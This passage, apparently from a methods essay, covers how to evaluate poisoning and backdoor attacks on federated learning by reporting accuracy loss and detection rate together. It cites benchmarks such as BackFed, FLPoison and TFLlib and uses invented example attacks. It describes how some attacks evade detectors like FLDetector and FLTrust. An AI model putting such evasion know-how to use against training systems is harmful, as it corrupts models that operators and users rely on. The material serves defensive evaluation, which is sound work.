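FLTrust also hardly distinguished PoisonedFL's malicious updates from honest ones, giving them average weight shares of 0.008 and 0.007 respectively. The malicious clients therefore had roughly the influence they would have had under equal weighting. They used it to push in the same direction every round, and accuracy on Purchase fell from 78.6 to 32.7 per cent.

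FLDetector, which flags clients that send inconsistent updates, classified every malicious client as honest on all five datasets. The attack's updates are consistent, so their damage accumulates and this detector misses them.

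## Reporting harm and stealth together

Accuracy loss and detection rate should be reported together, because an attack poses little threat if the server removes the malicious updates or if those updates do no damage. An evaluator has to measure both for the same attack under the same conditions, and publish enough detail for others to check the result.

### A procedure

1. Describe the attacker: how many clients it controls, how they enter the system, how often they take part, what they know about the defence and whether they share training data.
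2. Describe the observer: whether the server sees individual updates, only their sum, or only the global model's accuracy, which test it applies, and what it does after a flag.
3. Fix the dataset, its division among clients, the model, the training settings and the attack strengths before looking at any results.
4. Train with and without the attack, under plain averaging and with the defence, using several seeds for all four runs.
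5. Calculate the accuracy loss for each seed and report the mean with its interval. Add the attack success rate for a backdoor, and losses per class or per client where they matter.
6. Record each malicious update's norm, distance and cosine similarity as percentiles of the honest values in the same round.
7. Set the detector to flag a fixed share of honest updates, such as 1 per cent, and measure the share of malicious updates that it flags.
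8. Repeat the attack at several strengths and plot accuracy loss against detection rate.

Most papers describe the attacker in too little detail. In *BackFed*, a benchmark of 14 backdoor attacks and 17 defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the settings of earlier studies. In some studies the attacker acted in a single round with a greatly enlarged update, in some at fixed intervals, and in some in every round of a chosen period. The Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. Studies also differed in whether the malicious clients all trained on the same poisoned data. Researchers have largely ignored this choice, but Dao and colleagues found that when the attacker manipulates training or updates directly, it greatly affects how well a backdoor works and how long it lasts.

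The observer may also notice how long a client takes. According to the 2026 conference version of *BackFed*, most backdoor attacks need so much extra training that a server with a time limit could stop them. An evaluator should therefore report the malicious clients' computing time alongside that of honest clients.

The evaluator can set the detector's threshold at the score that only 1 per cent of honest updates exceed in a clean run, then use that threshold in attacked runs with different seeds. An attack changes the global model, which may change the honest updates, so the evaluator has to measure the false alarm rate again under attack. Some rules have no adjustable threshold. If Multi-Krum keeps 40 of 50 updates, it discards ten in every round, so its false alarm rate without an attack is 20 per cent. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would set the other detectors to the same rate.

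The server can also run a detector and record its flags but still average all the updates. The accuracy loss and the detection rate then come from the same training run. In a run where the server removes flagged updates, the model develops differently and clients send different updates, so the detection rate may change and is worth reporting for both runs.

### Plotting loss against detection

The plot has the detection rate on the horizontal axis and the accuracy loss with filtering off on the vertical axis. Each attack is a curve with one point per attack strength. Strength can mean the factor by which malicious clients multiply their updates, or the share of their training data they alter. The false alarm rate and the number of malicious clients are the same for every point.

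Stronger attacks usually do more damage and are easier to detect, so the curves tend to rise to the right. In a Fashion-MNIST example from *PCDM* (2026), malicious clients train on poisoned images generated by a diffusion model. More noise in the vector that controls the poisoning lowered the global model's accuracy further but also increased the distance between updates. The paper treats a distance below 15 as sufficiently stealthy. That threshold doesn't carry over to a system where the spread of honest clients' updates is different, but a detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means the same thing in both systems.

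Suppose an evaluator tests two invented attacks, X and Y, at four strengths each:

| Strength | X: detection rate (%) | X: loss (points) | Y: detection rate (%) | Y: loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | 60 | 18 | 55 | 26 |
| 8 | 99 | 40 | 98 | 45 |

The most dangerous attacks lie towards the upper left of the plot, where accuracy loss is high and detection is rare. At strength 2, X is more dangerous than Y on both measures, because it causes a larger loss (10 points against 9) and the server detects it less often (20 per cent against 25). At strength 4, Y is more dangerous than X on both measures.

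Neither attack is worse overall, because their curves cross at a detection rate of about 30 per cent. X does more damage below that rate, and Y does more above it. The attacks should be compared at equal detection rates rather than equal strengths, because doubling an update in one attack may not be equivalent to doubling it in the other.

Small differences may be due to chance. The evaluator can calculate the loss and the detection rate separately for each seed, then draw error bars for both around each plotted point. If the error bars extend 2 points either side of each loss, the gap between losses of 10 and 9 would not show that X does more damage at strength 2.

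For a backdoor, the vertical axis should show the attack success rate minus the rate in the clean run. The evaluator should also plot success against time. When all ten clients relabelled circles as donuts in *Federated Art Chase*, the success rate passed 50 per cent in round 6 and 80 per cent in round 7, then stayed at about 98 per cent until round 50. A server that needed ten rounds of evidence before removing a client would have acted too late.

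### Three attacks compared

The following invented example combines loss and detection into one estimate. The losses come from runs with filtering off, and the detection rate is the probability that the server catches the attack:

| Attack | Loss with filtering off (points) | Detection rate (%) | Expected loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 95 | 1.5 |
| B | 12 | 30 | 8.4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 2.8 |

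If catching an attack prevents all of its harm, the expected loss is

$$L_{\text{expected}} = L_{\text{off}}\,(1 - D)$$

where $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss with filtering off and $D$ is the detection rate. For attack A, this gives 30 × 0.05, or 1.5 points. A is the most harmful attack without a filter and the least harmful with one. B becomes the most harmful and C comes second. None of the three is worse than another on both counts, because the attacks that cause more damage are also easier to catch.

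The new ranking is only partly reliable. If A's detection rate were 90 per cent instead of 95, its expected loss would rise to 3 points and it would overtake C. An error of that size is quite possible in a small test. To overtake B, A would need a detection rate below 72 per cent, which is much less likely.

The order also depends on how much damage the attacker does before the server reacts. If a share $r$ of the harm remains even when the server catches the attack, the expected loss is

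$$L_{\text{expected}} = L_{\text{off}}\,\bigl(1 - D(1 - r)\bigr)$$

If a quarter of the harm remains, the expected losses are 8.6 points for A, 9.3 for B and 2.9 for C. If more than about 28 per cent remains, A is again the most harmful attack. An evaluator can estimate $r$ by recording how far accuracy has fallen when the server first removes the malicious clients, and how much of that drop remains at the end of training.

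The calculation works best when the server either stops the whole attack or misses it. It is less reliable when $D$ is a share of updates, because removing 95 per cent of malicious updates need not remove 95 per cent of the harm. Suppose each round contains ten malicious updates and the server has an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each one. At least one still gets through in 40 per cent of rounds, and under plain averaging one large update can ruin the model.

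The same formula shows why an evaluator should test several strengths. The expected losses at the four strengths are 3.8, 8.0, 7.2 and 0.4 points for X in the earlier table, and 1.9, 6.8, 11.7 and 0.9 points for Y. Both attacks do the least damage at the full strength of 8, when the server catches nearly every attempt. An evaluator who tested only that strength would conclude that the filter stops both attacks.

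This discount applies only to a loss measured with the defence off. Suppose attack B lowers accuracy by 9 points when the server removes the updates it flags. That loss already includes the effect of filtering, so multiplying it by 0.7 to get 6.3 points would count the filtering twice. The measured 9 points should replace the estimate of 8.4, since the measurement doesn't depend on the assumption that detection prevents all harm. The estimate is useful mainly when no such measurement is available, for instance when a paper reports detection rates but gives losses only with the defence off.

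### Problems with single scores

Readers often want one number by which to rank attacks, but very different attacks can receive the same score. One example is targeted attack impact, the sum of relative accuracy and attack success rate that Zhang and colleagues use for backdoors in the FLPoison benchmark. Two invented attacks on a model with 80 per cent clean accuracy show the difficulty:

| | Accuracy under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Targeted attack impact |
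|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a few inputs | 76 | 55 | 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.50 |
| Attack that ruins the model | 48 | 90 | 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50 |

An operator could easily miss the fall of 4 points in the first row. A fall of 32 points would probably lead to an investigation, and the operator could then restore an older model. In the score, a lost point of relative accuracy cancels a gained point of attack success, but there is no reason why an attacker or an operator should value them equally.

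Near-ties also occur in the benchmark's own results. On MNIST with similar data and several local training steps, model replacement reduced average accuracy to 61.4 per cent and succeeded on 58.4 per cent of the attacker's inputs. Label flipping reduced average accuracy to 91.4 per cent and succeeded on 25.5 per cent. The clean accuracy was 98.5 per cent, so the scores are 1.21 and 1.18, even though model replacement lowered accuracy by 37 points and label flipping lowered it by 7.

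Zhang and colleagues use a matching score for defences, called targeted defence robustness:

$$\text{TDR} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

The best possible value is 2, and the two best defences, FLAME and Multi-Krum, reached about 1.75. A defence could score 1.75 by preserving all the accuracy and letting the backdoor work a quarter of the time, or by blocking the backdoor completely and losing a quarter of the accuracy. If the clean accuracy comes from a run with the defence on, the score also leaves out how much the defence lowers accuracy when nobody attacks.

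Neither score includes a detection rate. The expected loss does, but like any single score, it can be the same for very different attacks. An expected loss of 8.4 points could come from an attack that lowers accuracy by 12 points and is detected 30 per cent of the time, or from one that lowers it by 42 points and is detected 80 per cent of the time. The second attack evades detection less often but does much more harm when it succeeds. A table that includes the expected loss should therefore also show the accuracy loss and the detection rate.

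### Effectiveness, stability and cost

Chen and colleagues argue for separately reporting how well an attack works, how stable its effect is and how much it reduces ordinary accuracy. Their TFLlib framework measures all three over the last tenth of training.

The backdoor simulations used 100 clients, of which 1 to 10 per cent were malicious, and selected ten per round. In the idealised setting, clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections, and several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. In the practical setting, clients differed in all three respects, and the results depended much more on the dataset.

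Results on two tabular datasets show why the three measures should be reported together. On Purchase100, the distributed backdoor attack had a high success rate, but ordinary accuracy collapsed, as described earlier. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the EdgeCase attack also had a high success rate but reduced accuracy comparatively little. EdgeCase builds its backdoor from inputs that rarely occur in ordinary data. A ranking by success rate alone could place the two attacks close together, but EdgeCase is the greater threat to an operator who watches only accuracy.

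The success of the distributed attack on Purchase100 also rose and fell as the share of malicious clients grew. Repeating the experiment at each share with several seeds would show whether this pattern is due to the attack or to chance. The standard deviation over the last rounds can't show this because it measures variation within one run, not between runs.

Chen and colleagues ran these tests without a defence, so their results show what an operator might notice in the model's performance, but not whether a server would flag the updates. A full account of a backdoor needs the detection rate as a fourth measure.

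A report on a backdoor attack may also need a measure of how long the backdoor lasts. Kaur and colleagues count the rounds after the attack ends until the success rate falls below a threshold and stays there, using thresholds from 50 down to 20 per cent. They also count the rounds until the success rate stops fluctuating, which they define by its standard deviation over ten rounds. This second count needs to be reported with the success rate, since a backdoor that works steadily on 90 per cent of inputs would count as stable. To allow time for such measurements, Dao and colleagues continue training for 300 rounds after each attack ends.

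### Why code and settings matter

Even carefully chosen measures can mislead if the code calculates them wrongly. The conference version of *BackFed* reports that errors in the official code of several attacks made them look more effective than they were. Under standard settings, several popular methods achieved only limited performance.

Dao and colleagues describe errors in their earlier version, including that most attacks added the trigger to a picture after preprocessing, although a real attacker would have to put it in the original picture. Suppose the software subtracts 0.5 from each pixel's brightness and divides by 0.25. Black, originally 0, becomes −2, and white, originally 1, becomes 2. A trigger with the value 3 would correspond to a brightness of 1.25, which can't occur in a real picture because it is brighter than white. A test with that trigger would therefore measure the success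 of an attack that nobody could carry out.

The researchers also object to the code of A3FL, an attack that adapts its trigger during training, because it allows pixel values between −2 and 2. They argue that these values must lie between 0 and 1, and report that the attack became much weaker when they enforced that range. But −2 to 2 is the right range under the preprocessing in the example above, so a reader needs the code for every step to judge which range is right for A3FL.

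Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it. The success rate could then be high just because the model had memorised the attacker's examples, even if the backdoor would fail on new ones. Evaluators can avoid this by setting aside test inputs that no malicious client uses in training.

Another error made an attack look stealthier than it was. The code for 3DFed, a backdoor attack designed to evade defences, included a version of DeepSight, a defence that groups similar updates to find suspicious ones. This version miscalculated distances, which made it much worse at detecting malicious updates. Before testing a new attack, an evaluator can guard against such errors by running the defence on an older attack that it is known to catch. If the detection rate is far below the published one, the code or settings need checking.

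Publishing code is not enough if the settings are missing. Chen and colleagues released the code for TFLlib, but their paper omits the exact triggers, target labels, shares of poisoned data and scaling factors where these differ between attacks. This makes their model replacement results hard to interpret. The attack had little success on Purchase100, but it normally works by enlarging the malicious update, which the paper's practical setting rules out. Without the scaling factor, a reader can't tell whether the attack failed under realistic conditions or the test had removed the part that makes it work.

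Evaluators should release the code, the configuration of every run, the seeds, the division of data among clients and the accuracy after each round. A file that labels every update as honest or malicious and lists its norm, distance, cosine and detector score would let readers recalculate the detection rate at another threshold without repeating the training.
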